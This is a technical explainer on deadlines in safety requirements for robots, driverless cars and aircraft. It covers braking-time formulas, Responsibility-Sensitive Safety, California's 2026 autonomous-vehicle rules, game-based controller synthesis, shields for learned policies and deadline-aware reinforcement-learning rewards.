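Garg recommends using both safety and liveness assertions. Safety assertions can also run in ordinary simulations, where liveness assertions often use up the memory. When a liveness proof doesn't finish, the engineer can divide it into stages. For example, the engineer can first prove that the circuit always gets from its first state to its second, then assume that result in the main proof.

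## Deadlines in requirements for vehicles, aircraft and robots

Proving that a robot meets its deadline does not show that the deadline is the right one, so the deadline has to be justified separately. A braking deadline follows from the laws of motion, and the deadline for a blood sample depends on how long the sample keeps. For driverless taxis, the law increasingly sets the deadline.

### A deadline from the laws of motion

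The hospital robot drives at 2 m/s, sees people up to 3 m ahead and brakes at 2 m/s². A machine that brakes from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 1 m here. The other 2 m are available for noticing the person and deciding to brake, and at 2 m/s they last 1 second. In general, a robot that sees $d$ metres ahead has

$$\tau = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

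seconds to start braking. If it starts within that time and keeps braking until it stops, it does not run into a person standing in its way. With exactly 1 second it stops with nothing to spare, so a careful hospital would subtract a margin.

This deadline serves a safety requirement, unlike the 120-tick deadline for a delivery. Requiring only that "the robot eventually brakes" would not protect the person, because a robot that has not braked reaches them after 1.5 seconds and could still satisfy the requirement by braking later.

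Clock ticks have to be short compared with the deadline. Suppose the deadline is one second, a tick lasts 0.1 seconds, and the camera takes one picture per tick. A person may come into view just after a picture, so up to 0.1 seconds can pass before a picture shows them. In the worst case, the robot then has only 9 ticks left before the deadline.

Small changes in the situation change the number a great deal.

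| Situation (sight distance 3 m) | Time to start braking |
|---|---|
| Robot at 2 m/s, person standing | 1.00 s |
| Robot at 1 m/s, person standing | 2.75 s |
| Robot at 3 m/s, person standing | 0.25 s |
| Robot at 2 m/s on a wet floor, braking at 1 m/s² | 0.50 s |
| Robot at 2 m/s, person walking towards it at 1 m/s | 0.33 s |
| Two such robots meeting head-on at 2 m/s each | 0.25 s |

Above about 3.5 m/s the formula gives a negative time, so no software is fast enough. The hospital has to limit the speed or fit a camera with a longer range.

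In the fifth row, the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, and may then walk into it. The hospital has to decide whether such a collision counts as the robot touching a person.

### Response time in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at the company Mobileye. They consider it impossible to guarantee that a car is never in an accident, since a car on a busy motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. A rule against ever being in that position would keep the car parked. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident.

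On a single lane, this means that the rear car must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ the response time. The smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ ,$$

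where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time if it accelerates as hard as the rules allow. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, assuming that it brakes with at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The last is the braking distance of the front car, which the rules assume never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. With a standing obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the one for the hospital robot.

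*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, explains that a rule without a response time would be unrealizable, because no controller can brake at the moment the need arises. The rule does not restrict what the car does during the response time, so the proof has to cover the worst case, full acceleration towards the danger.

The response time strongly affects the distance. For example, suppose two cars both drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative values of 2 m/s² for the acceleration, 4 m/s² for the weakest braking and 8 m/s² for the strongest.

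| Response time | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 56.5 m |
| 2 s | 91.0 m |

An engineer can also read the formula backwards. If the car follows at 60 m, its computers have 1.1 seconds to respond.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous from the time $t_b$ when the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, and require a "proper response". Until $t_b+\rho$, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than $a_{\text{accel}}$. From then on, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more for as long as the situation stays dangerous. A car already stopped in a dangerous situation must not start moving.

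The proof that such a car never hits the one in front proceeds one dangerous episode at a time. No collision can happen while the distance is safe. When the distance becomes unsafe, the definition of $d_{\min}$ guarantees that the proper response prevents a collision until either the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. If the car has stopped, it starts again only once the distance is safe, and the argument repeats.

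The proof also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If it brakes harder, the cars may crash, and the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. A higher value makes the assumption hold more often but requires larger gaps. In the extreme case, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example raises the distance for a 1-second response from 56.5 to 81.5 m. The paper argues that regulators should set these values, possibly with different ones for human drivers, for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads.

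None of these rules requires the car to arrive anywhere, so a parked car satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a "useful" policy that does not block traffic, but they pursue it by choosing parameters rather than by requiring progress. Sogokon and colleagues report a different criticism, that RSS focuses on not causing accidents when it should focus on avoiding them altogether.

The original proofs were written by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a theorem prover and found some inconsistencies in the process. They also treat the response time slightly differently, as the age of a car's information, so at time $t$ a car acts on what it knew about the others at some moment between $t-\rho$ and $t$. From this model they drew five challenge problems,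 four of them about safety and liveness, and concluded that none of nine verification tools could express them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified RSS for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. When they drive towards each other, the safe distance has to cover both cars' response times. Two hospital robots with response times of 1 second each would need to see each other from 6 m away.

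### Writing the number into a requirement

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and translates them into temporal logic. Each requirement has separate fields, including component, timing and response. The timing field accepts "eventually" or "within" followed by a duration, so the hospital could write that upon a request the robot shall eventually deliver, or shall deliver within 120 ticks. Switching between the two takes a few keystrokes, but FRET cannot check whether the deadline is suitable for the corridor.

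An engineer who chooses "eventually" in FRET has to supply a time limit before R2U2 can check the requirement. R2U2 is a monitor that NASA researchers developed for unmanned aircraft, and it checks requirements during flight. It works with mission-time LTL, in which every temporal operator has a time limit.

Many published robot missions have no deadline. The survey by Sogokon and colleagues gives the example of a robot that must visit every window area on a floor, with a separate "eventually" requirement for each area. That is enough for planning a route, which only requires that the robot reach every area. For real-time systems, the survey points to logics with time limits, such as metric temporal logic.

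Traffic and aviation rules often give no numbers because they are meant for people. In the Rules of the Air, two aircraft approaching head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right, but the rule sets no deadline. A German overtaking rule forbids drivers changing lanes from endangering anyone behind them. Sogokon and colleagues describe how Rizaldi and others had to define "endangered" precisely before they could formalise the rule. Defining the word for a car's software means choosing distances and times that the legislator never discussed.

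Sometimes a requirement should have no deadline. In the European Train Control System, a function called a train trip applies the emergency brake and must not release it until the train is stationary and the driver has acknowledged the trip. The driver has no time limit for doing so. A deadline would make little sense, because the train waits with its brakes on, and releasing them after two minutes without an acknowledgement would defeat the purpose of requiring one.

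### Time limits in regulations

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes this as technology that steers a car and controls its speed on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver. A revised version of the regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), came into force on 4 January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revision raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

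When such a car cannot continue on its own, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. Under an earlier UNECE edition, any on-board display the driver was using for other activities must switch off "as soon as" the car issues this demand. Taken literally, this is a bounded response with a limit of zero. No real display can meet that limit, so whoever tests the car has to decide how many milliseconds of delay to allow.

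If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. Normally it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning this manoeuvre. This minimum wait is a safety property because a finite recording can prove a violation, such as a car beginning after 6 seconds. A car that begins after 60 seconds still meets the requirement, so ruling out such a long delay requires a separate maximum wait. During the first 10 seconds the car must continue to drive itself safely, covering 361 m at 130 km/h.

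California changed its rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, calls this the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The new limits on response times are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 1 July 2026, manufacturers applying for a driverless testing permit for vehicles under 10,001 pounds have had to certify that they meet the first three requirements below. Under the fourth, they must describe how the vehicle stops.

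| What starts the clock | What has to follow | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official calls the dedicated telephone line | Support staff with "situational awareness" of the vehicle pick up | "within 30 seconds" |
| An official near the vehicle makes a request through its voice device | The official reaches support staff | "within 30 seconds" |
| An official sends an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area to keep clear | The manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | "within two minutes" |
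| The driving system fails so badly that it cannot carry out its normal fallback | The vehicle comes to a controlled stop | none |

The first limit covers only the time until suitable staff pick up the call, so it might not rule out a case like the 53-minute hold during the San Francisco power failure. If they picked up after five seconds and then put the caller on hold, the call would seem to meet the limit as written.

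The third limit is easy to misquote. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in the trade press, reports that manufacturers must ensure that their fleets exit the marked areas within two minutes. The regulation only gives the manufacturer two minutes to issue the direction. In formulas, with time in seconds, the two versions are

$$\Box(\mathit{message} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 120}\,\mathit{direction}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box(\mathit{message} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 120}\,\mathit{area\ clear}).$$

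A car that receives the direction after 119 seconds and then sits in the area for an hour satisfies the formula on the left and violates the one on the right. The difference is deliberate. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters thought the draft went beyond what the state's Vehicle Code requires. The department agreed and changed the definition of an avoidance area to refer to the manufacturer's duty to issue a direction.

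A good argument for the change is that a manufacturer controls when it sends a message to its cars but not the traffic around them, and a car boxed in by fire engines cannot leave. The manufacturer can therefore guarantee the first formula but not the second. The firefighters, however, need the area clear, and they can infer little from the two-minute limit about when that will happen.

California DMV's rules for commercial service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, set no time limit for a vehicle to come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system. Manufacturers have to describe how the vehicle would do this, including how it would move away from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". A single limit would be hard to choose, since a car in a tunnel may need much longer to find a safe place than one beside an empty car park.

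### Deadlines that are too tight or too loose

Suppose the hospital sets the braking deadline at 0.5 seconds, although the laws of motion allow 1 second, and the robot usually starts braking after 0.7. The monitor then raises an alarm at every encounter, even though the robot always stops with 60 cm to spare, so people start ignoring the monitor.

If the deadline is 1.5 seconds, a robot that starts braking after 1.4 seconds meets it and still hits the person. The robot has driven 2.8 m by the time it brakes, and it is still moving at 1.8 m/s when it reaches the person 20 cm later. The monitor reports no violation, and the proof that the robot meets its deadline is correct. The mistake is inferring "never touches a person" from the deadline, and no tool checks that inference unless someone includes the robot's motion in the model.

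For deliveries, a loose deadline has milder consequences. A controller that saves battery by driving slowly may take all 120 ticks every time, even when it could deliver in 60. The deadline permits this needless delay, though "eventually" permits far longer ones. If the deadline is tight, the robot will miss it whenever visitors crowd the corridor, and these misses may hide others whose cause is worth fixing.

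A single deadline also has to cover many situations. One second to start braking is stricter than necessary at 1 m/s and too loose at 3 m/s. The hospital could require braking to start within $\tau(v)$ seconds, a limit that depends on the speed $v$. RSS instead fixes the response time and lets the distance depend on the speeds, which is convenient because a car can change its distance more easily than the speed of its computers.

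### Adding up the deadlines of the parts

A robot's response usually passes through several components. Suppose a ward cancels a request and the robot must turn round within 10 seconds. The hospital gives the sensing software 2 seconds to register the message, the planner 3 seconds to find a new route and the motors 5 seconds to carry out the turn. The transitivity theorem for bounded response then guarantees the total:

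$$\frac{\Box(\mathit{cancel} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 2}\,\mathit{registered}) \qquad \Box(\mathit{registered} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 3}\,\mathit{planned}) \qquad \Box(\mathit{planned} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\,\mathit{turned})}{\Box(\mathit{cancel} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 10}\,\mathit{turned})}$$

The line means that the formula below it follows from those above.

Requirements that use "eventually" can be combined without this arithmetic. If every cancellation is eventually registered, every registered cancellation eventually leads to a plan, and every plan eventually leads to a turn, then every cancellation eventually leads to a turn. This would still hold if a supplier replaced the planner with one that takes 4 seconds. With deadlines, the slower planner would raise the total to 11 seconds, and the hospital would have to shorten another component's deadline by a second or accept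 a later turn.

The planner's 3 seconds have to include the time a message waits for the planner to start, which is easy to overlook. If the planner runs once per second, a message that arrives just after a run has started waits almost a second for the next one. If the 3 seconds don't include this wait, the total is 11 seconds again. Retries add more time. If the planner may fail twice before it succeeds and each attempt takes up to 3 seconds, the three attempts can take 9 seconds, which brings the total to 16. An "eventually" requirement would allow this delay, because it only requires the planner to succeed at some point.

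A component's time budget can also be stricter than the hospital needs. Suppose the robot takes 0.5 seconds to register a cancellation, 4 seconds to plan and 5 seconds to turn round. It meets the overall deadline by finishing in 9.5 seconds, but the planner has exceeded its budget. The hospital could let the planner use any time the sensing software leaves over, but then nobody could verify the planner on its own. Separate budgets are worth some unnecessary alarms if the components come from different suppliers.

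When people are part of the chain, the budget must also include their delay. The California DMV rules require a manufacturer to state in its safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) both the average and the maximum delay in the data exchange between a vehicle and its remote assistant. Only the maximum matters for a deadline, so if the delay averages 0.2 seconds but can reach 3 seconds, the budget has to reserve 3 seconds.

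Deadlines add up only when one component waits for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case where several responses run side by side. If a car is too close to several others, it works out for each of them how much it may accelerate and obeys the strictest of these limits. This works because none of the required responses rules out another. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. (A delivery deadline can conflict with keeping clear of people in a similar way.)

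### When the hardware changes

Every deadline proof depends on both the time the task allows and the time the machine takes, and new hardware can change either.

Suppose the robot takes 0.8 seconds to start braking: 0.1 for the camera, 0.3 to recognise the person, 0.2 to decide and 0.2 for the brakes to engage. The deadline is 1 second, so the proof succeeds. The hospital then buys a recognition program that is more accurate but takes 0.6 seconds on the same processor. The total is now 1.1 seconds, so the proof fails.

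A heavier load has the same effect because it shortens the time the robot has to start braking. If a full medicine cabinet reduces the braking deceleration from 2 to 1.4 m/s², the robot needs 1.43 m to stop and must start braking within 0.79 seconds. Taking 0.8 seconds is now too slow, even though the software hasn't changed. A proof that the robot eventually brakes remains valid after both changes, so it doesn't help the hospital assess either one.

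If verifiers treat timing values as parameters, they don't have to repeat a proof when a value changes. The RSS proof holds for every response time $\rho$, so a manufacturer that installs slower computers can put the new value into the formula and have its vehicles keep the larger distance. The proofs about failure detectors described earlier have the same advantage because they hold for all message delays $\Delta$. Engineers must still measure the new value and make sure that it is an upper bound. This is often harder than the algebra, because the longest delay in a week of tests may not be the longest possible.

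### After a missed deadline

Once a robot misses a deadline, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy the requirement. If the requirement is "this parcel arrives within 120 ticks" and the parcel is late, the requirement is violated whether the robot delivers it at tick 121 or throws it away. A human driver would hurry, but a controller built only to satisfy the formula has no reason to deliver at all. The repeating version, "every request gets a delivery within 120 ticks", has a larger version of this problem. One late parcel violates it permanently, whether the robot serves all later requests or none.

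The time limit can even switch off a safety requirement. The survey by Sogokon and colleagues includes the formula

$$(\Diamond_{[0,T]}\,\mathit{Target}) \wedge (\Box_{[0,T]}\,\mathit{Safe}),$$

in which a system has to reach its target and stay in safe states for $T$ time units. That is reasonable if the mission ends at time $T$. If the robot drives on, nothing in the formula forbids it to hit someone afterwards. The hospital should leave the limit off the second half and write $\Box\,\mathit{Safe}$.

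The hospital can keep "eventually" beside the deadline by specifying $\Diamond_{\le 120}\,\mathit{deliver}$ and $\Diamond\,\mathit{deliver}$ as two requirements with separate verdicts. If no delivery has happened by tick 120, a monitor then reports the first as violated and the second as undecided, and the controller still has a requirement to meet. Joining the two with "and" into a single formula would mean the same as the deadline alone, since a delivery within 120 ticks is also an eventual delivery. The specification must also give the first requirement priority, or a synthesis tool may produce a controller that aims only for the second from the start.

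The hospital can also add a second deadline, say 300 ticks. Again this has to be a separate requirement, because meeting the earlier deadline implies meeting the later one. Unlike "eventually", the second deadline can be refuted by a log. It also allows different reactions to different delays. After 120 ticks the robot might tell the ward that the parcel is late, and after 300 a porter might fetch it. Missing the second deadline brings back the original problem, so the hospital may still want "eventually" as a last resort.

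The third repair demands a fallback action:

$$\Box\big(\mathit{request} \rightarrow (\Diamond_{\le 120}\,\mathit{deliver} \;\vee\; \Diamond_{\le 130}\,\mathit{call\ porter})\big).$$

If the robot can't deliver in time, it must call a porter by tick 130. This is still a safety property, and the robot can satisfy it even when the corridor is blocked, because calling a porter only takes a working radio. Automated lane keeping uses the same idea. The car cannot make the driver take over, but it can carry out its own manoeuvre if the driver does not.

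This wording also permits a robot that calls a porter for every request and never leaves its bay. Forbidding calls before tick 120 does not help much, because the robot can wait in its bay until then. The hospital must also limit the number of calls, for example to one in any 20 consecutive requests. Such a limit is a weakly hard constraint of the kind used for random delays.

A requirement can also state what the robot must do at every moment when it is late. In RSS, for example, the proper response requires the car to brake once the response time is over, for as long as the situation is dangerous, so a car that starts braking too late still has to brake. The hospital could likewise require the robot to serve a ward before all others whenever that ward's request is more than 120 ticks old. It could then count the ticks at which the robot breaks this rule, to distinguish a brief lapse from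 a lasting failure.

Any fallback needs its own requirements. The California rules define a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Several of the taxis in San Francisco came to a stable stop in the middle of a junction. A limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane would address this, and the new rules may provide the data for choosing one. They require manufacturers with a driverless testing permit to report every vehicle immobilization to the department each month, including the date, time, location and speed limit of the road.

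## Building controllers that must meet deadlines safely

Synthesis constructs a controller from the specification, whereas verification checks an existing one. Synthesis treats the controller's surroundings as an opponent. If the hospital robot has to meet its requirements whatever the visitors do, synthesis must account for the visitors' behavior that would hinder it most.

### A game against the visitors

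*Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) describes games in which two players move a token along the edges of a graph forever. Each state belongs to one player, who picks the next edge from it. Suppose that, on the following map, the robot picks a direction and the people in the building then decide the outcome.

| Place | The robot's choices, and where each may lead |
|---|---|
| bay | wait (bay); leave (corridor) |
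| corridor | wait (corridor); main hall (ward, or back to the corridor if visitors block the way); service passage (passage); ramp (ramp) |
| passage | go on (ward) |
| ramp | go on (loading dock) |
| loading dock | go on (corridor, or contact with a driver) |
| ward | leave (corridor); serve the isolation room (isolation room) |
| isolation room | leave (quarantine) |
| quarantine | wait (quarantine) |

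In a safety game, the robot must avoid contact forever. An algorithm removes losing states until none are left, and the robot can avoid contact forever from any state that remains.

1. Remove every state that already violates the requirement.
2. Remove every state in which each of the robot's choices may lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

Here the algorithm first removes the state of contact, then the loading dock, then the ramp. It keeps the corridor because three of the corridor's four choices avoid the ramp. The robot can stay safe forever from any of the remaining six places, and it may make any choice that cannot lead out of them.

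The states in which the robot has a choice whose every outcome lies in a set $U$ are the controllable predecessors of $U$, written $\mathrm{CPre}(U)$. The algorithm computes

$$W_0 = \text{all states without contact}, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_i),$$

and stops when the set no longer changes. The final set is $W$. According to *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019), this takes time proportional to the number of edges.

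A robot that waits in its bay forever also wins the safety game, so the hospital also requires it to keep making deliveries, either to the ward or to the isolation room. The algorithm for the resulting game works on the safe places.

1. Find the states from which the robot can force a delivery, whatever people do. They form the attractor of the delivery states.
2. Remove all other states, and every state from which people can force the robot into one of those.
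3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

The robot can't make another delivery once it is in quarantine. This rules out quarantine and also the isolation room, whose only exit leads there. From the other four places, the robot can always force another delivery as long as it uses the service passage and never serves the isolation room.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges, and there may be almost as many rounds as states. The faster method in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) takes time proportional to the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states and 100,000 edges, this reduces the worst case from about 100 million steps to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

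A winning strategy for progress is harder to write down than one for safety. The robot may try the main hall any finite number of times, but not forever, because visitors could block it every time. A list of permitted choices can't express this limit.

Some specifications have no controller that satisfies them. Wiltsche notes that a robot can visit each location repeatedly only if the map is strongly connected, meaning every location is reachable from every other. The map of a hospital with a quarantine room like this one is not strongly connected. Synthesis takes only polynomial time for some classes of specification, and Wiltsche names the large state space of the resulting controllers as the main limitation. Synthesising controllers for several cooperating robots is undecidable in general.

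### Working backwards from the deadline

Suppose the robot must reach the ward within $k$ steps and stay safe. The algorithm starts at the deadline, when no steps are left, and works backwards. With $G$ as the set of goal states,

$$R_0 = G \cap W, \qquad R_k = W \cap \big(G \cup \mathrm{CPre}(R_{k-1})\big).$$

Using all states without contact instead of $W$ would let the robot arrive on time in a state where it can't avoid a later collision.

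| Steps left | Places from which the robot can guarantee arrival | Choices in the corridor that keep the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ward | none |
| 1 | ward, passage | none |
| 2 | ward, passage, corridor | service passage |
| 3 | ward, passage, corridor, bay | service passage, main hall, wait |

With three steps left, the robot can try the main hall and still have two steps for the passage if visitors block the hall. With two steps left, it has to take the passage. A controller that tracks only the robot's position can't distinguish these cases. It could always take the passage, which meets every deadline the robot can guarantee on this map, but it would never use the hall, even if the hall saved battery and there was plenty of time.

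The controller's state has to include the number of steps left before the deadline. A deadline of 120 steps multiplies the number of states by up to 121, as a step counter does in a model checker.

The sets $R_k$ stop growing after fewer rounds than there are states. If a state is not in any of them, the robot cannot guarantee arrival from there by any deadline. It cannot guarantee eventual arrival either, because the attractor of the ward is the union of these sets. So in a finite game without fairness assumptions, a robot that can guarantee arrival can also guarantee it by a fixed deadline.

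### A safe route and a shortcut

Knowing the time left is essential when the choices carry different risks. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where the safe route to the ward takes 10 steps. A shortcut takes 4, but on 2% of trips by the shortcut, the robot collides with someone and does not arrive.

| Steps left at the fork | Chance of punctual arrival, safe route | Chance of punctual arrival, shortcut | Choice that maximises it |
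|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 | 0.98 | safe route |
| 4 to 9 | 0 | 0.98 | shortcut |
| fewer than 4 | 0 | 0 | either |

A controller that maximises the chance of arriving on time takes the shortcut when 9 steps are left. It may also take the shortcut when 3 steps are left, even though the robot will be late anyway, because a late delivery and a collision count the same in its objective.

If the robot serves 20,000 requests a year and one trip in twenty reaches the fork with 4 to 9 steps left, it takes the shortcut 1,000 times and collides with about 20 people. A deadline long enough for the safe route would prevent all of these collisions.

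If the robot reaches the fork with fewer than 10 steps left, no controller can satisfy both "never touches a person" and the deadline. The first requirement rules out the shortcut, and the safe route takes too long. If visitors can delay the robot that much, a synthesis tool reports that no controller exists, even though most trips would go well.

The hospital can resolve the conflict by ranking the contact requirement above the punctuality requirement. The robot then always takes the safe route and delivers 1,000 parcels late. The hospital should also keep the requirement to deliver eventually, ranked below the other two.

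Under a strict ranking, the robot accepts any number of late deliveries to avoid even the slightest risk of a collision. The alternative is to weigh lateness against collisions. If a punctual delivery is worth 1, a late one 0 and a collision $-c$, the shortcut has an expected value of $0.98 - 0.02c$, so the robot avoids it only if $c$ is above 49. Somebody has to choose $c$, and if they chose 40, the robot would take the shortcut and all 20 collisions would return.

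Extending the deadline keeps both guarantees. If the robot always reaches the fork within 30 steps of the request, a deadline of 40 steps is enough. But this works only if there is an upper limit on how long visitors can delay the robot, and the longer deadline also applies to trips when nobody is in the way.

The robot can also warn the ward that the parcel will be late before a monitor could report a missed deadline. It can do this when it reaches the fork with 9 steps left, and the warning is certain to be right provided the robot has ruled out the shortcut. If the robot instead sends a warning whenever it loses its guarantee, some warnings can be wrong. In the corridor with one step left, for example, the main hall may still turn out to be clear.

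For a hospital, ranking the requirements and warning the ward early seems the best combination, because it prevents the collisions and gives staff time to send someone else. If the warnings become frequent, the deadline is probably too short.

### Shields for safety, deadlines and progress

Machine learning gives many robots a policy, a rule that assigns each possible action a probability in each situation. A shield monitors the policy and replaces any action that would lead to a violation of the specification. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields that operate during training from shields added to a finished policy. Shields added afterwards treat the policy as a black box, so engineers can often change the specification without retraining the policy.

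An ordinary safety shield is built directly from the safety game. It allows every choice that stays within $W$ and replaces the rest. Suppose that in the corridor the policy always chooses the ramp, and the shield replaces this choice with a safe one. If the safe choice is to wait, the same thing happens at the next tick, and the robot stays in the corridor for ever even though each intervention was correct.

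With a deadline, the same kind of shield can prevent this. Given the number of steps left, it can allow every choice that still guarantees the robot will arrive on time. In the corridor, it allows the robot to wait when three steps are left but requires it to take the service passage when two are left. This works only if the robot starts early enough.

For progress without a deadline, Anand and colleagues use a strategy template, which sorts the important choices into three kinds. The robot must never make an unsafe choice. It may make a co-live choice only finitely often, such as leaving the bay when it must eventually stay parked. If it keeps returning to a place with a live group, it must keep making choices from that group. On the hospital map, the ramp and the isolation room are unsafe, and the service passage forms a live group in the corridor.

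Counters turn these conditions on infinite runs into something the shield can apply at each step. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield first computes

$$w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live and the robot has taken it } n \text{ times} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, m & \text{if } a \text{ is in a live group that the robot has passed up } m \text{ times in a row} \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

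The shield replaces negative values with 0 and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then drops every action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales the rest. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ determines how strongly the shield intervenes. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for example to send the robot to its charger when the battery is low.

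Suppose the policy waits in the corridor with probability 0.9 and takes the passage with probability 0.1, and that $\gamma = 0.1$. After the robot has passed up the passage 5 times, the probability of taking it is 0.4, and after 20 times it is 0.7. The robot has a 62% chance of leaving the corridor within its first four ticks there. With $\theta = 0.05$, the shield rules out waiting once the robot has passed up the passage 170 times, and the robot has to leave. With $\gamma = 1$, this happens after 17 times. For fixed settings and a fixed policy, the shield therefore limits the wait in this example, although the specification contains no deadline.

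Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies its specification if the robot starts in a state from which this is possible. The shield requires information about which moves the map allows, but not about how likely their outcomes are. They also prove that, for small enough $\gamma$ and $\theta$, any permitted run of a given length has nearly the same probability as it would without the shield. The shield then intervenes only gently, but progress is slower.

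Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, running each test for 100,000 steps. The simulated robot had learned to collect rewards and now also had to keep visiting certain cells. A simpler method, which only made the policy more random, also reached the cells repeatedly, but mostly by wandering into them. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited them much more often. Anand and colleagues could not compare their shield with the closest earlier ones because those tools were not accessible. In a second test, the shield guided a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely anywhere to the landing pad, but they give no success rate. The group's project page, MPI-SWS's *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, mentions an extension to AI agents that use software tools.

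### Marking tasks that must finish

Progress requirements can also be part of the programming language. In behavioral programming, a program consists of modules that each express one requirement. Before every event, each module states which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks. A central mechanism then picks an event that some module requests and none blocks. This enforces safety requirements, but a module can't guarantee that an event it requests will ever happen.

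Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024), in *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, use a railway crossing to show the problem. Freight trains and maintenance trains must each approach at least three times, and a maintenance train must come between any two freight trains. One module requests exactly three maintenance trains. If all three come before the first freight train, the second freight train can never come, and passenger trains may keep passing forever without any module breaking a rule about what it may do.

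Yaacov and colleagues' remedy is a "must-finish" flag, which a module sets while its task is incomplete. A run is live if no module keeps its flag set forever. To choose events that lead to live runs, they first translate the program into a one-player version of the repeated-progress game and avoid every event that leaves the winning states.

They also describe a method based on rewards. The program gets $-1$ when it enters a must-finish state, $+1$ when it leaves one and 0 otherwise, and later rewards count slightly less. Before choosing an event, the mechanism adds the rewards so far to the highest expected total of rewards after that event. It permits the event only if the sum is above $-1$. Suppose a program with no open task enters a must-finish state that it can never leave. It gets $-1$ and no later reward, so the sum is exactly $-1$ and the mechanism forbids the event. If the program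 can still finish, the later $+1$ raises the sum above $-1$.

With one such requirement, every live run passes this test, and a run whose events are chosen at random from those permitted is live with probability 1. If the requirements conflict, the mechanism reaches a point where it cannot permit any event, which alerts the specifier. But the flag does not limit how long a task may stay open, so a freight train could still wait for any number of passenger trains.

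Yaacov and colleagues then replaced the exact calculation with a neural network that learned by trial and error. They varied the crossing's size from about 3,000 states to an estimated 11.6 billion, and the median learning time stayed between 0.4 and 35 seconds. The network learned to produce just one valid run in each case, which is easier than finding all permitted events.

### Learning to arrive on time

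Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards, so the designer has to express a controller's deadline as a reward. A common method rewards the robot for getting closer to its goal, which encourages it to arrive as soon as possible. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* that arriving as soon as possible is a different aim from arriving on time. A robot that has two steps to make a one-step trip can wait for one step and still arrive on time, though not as soon as possible.

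In a system without randomness, the fastest policy meets the deadline if any policy does. With randomness, the policy that is fastest on average can miss a deadline that another policy always meets. Suppose one route takes 5 steps on 90% of trips and 50 steps on the rest, and another always takes 10. The first averages 9.5 steps, but only the second always meets a deadline of 12 steps.

Liu and colleagues design a reward so that every policy that meets the deadline earns the same total. It gives the robot 1 for each step closer to the goal, adds 10 when the robot arrives, and subtracts the earlier rewards over the remaining steps. A robot that starts three cells from its goal with a deadline of five steps might earn $1, 1, 10, -1, -1$, or it might wait two steps first and earn $0, 0, 1, 1, 8$. Both add up to 10. The learner still gets useful feedback at every step, which a single reward at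 the end would not provide.

Such a reward depends on the steps left and on past rewards, so the controller's state must include both. Otherwise, two situations could look identical to the controller but have different rewards, which the usual learning algorithms assume cannot happen.

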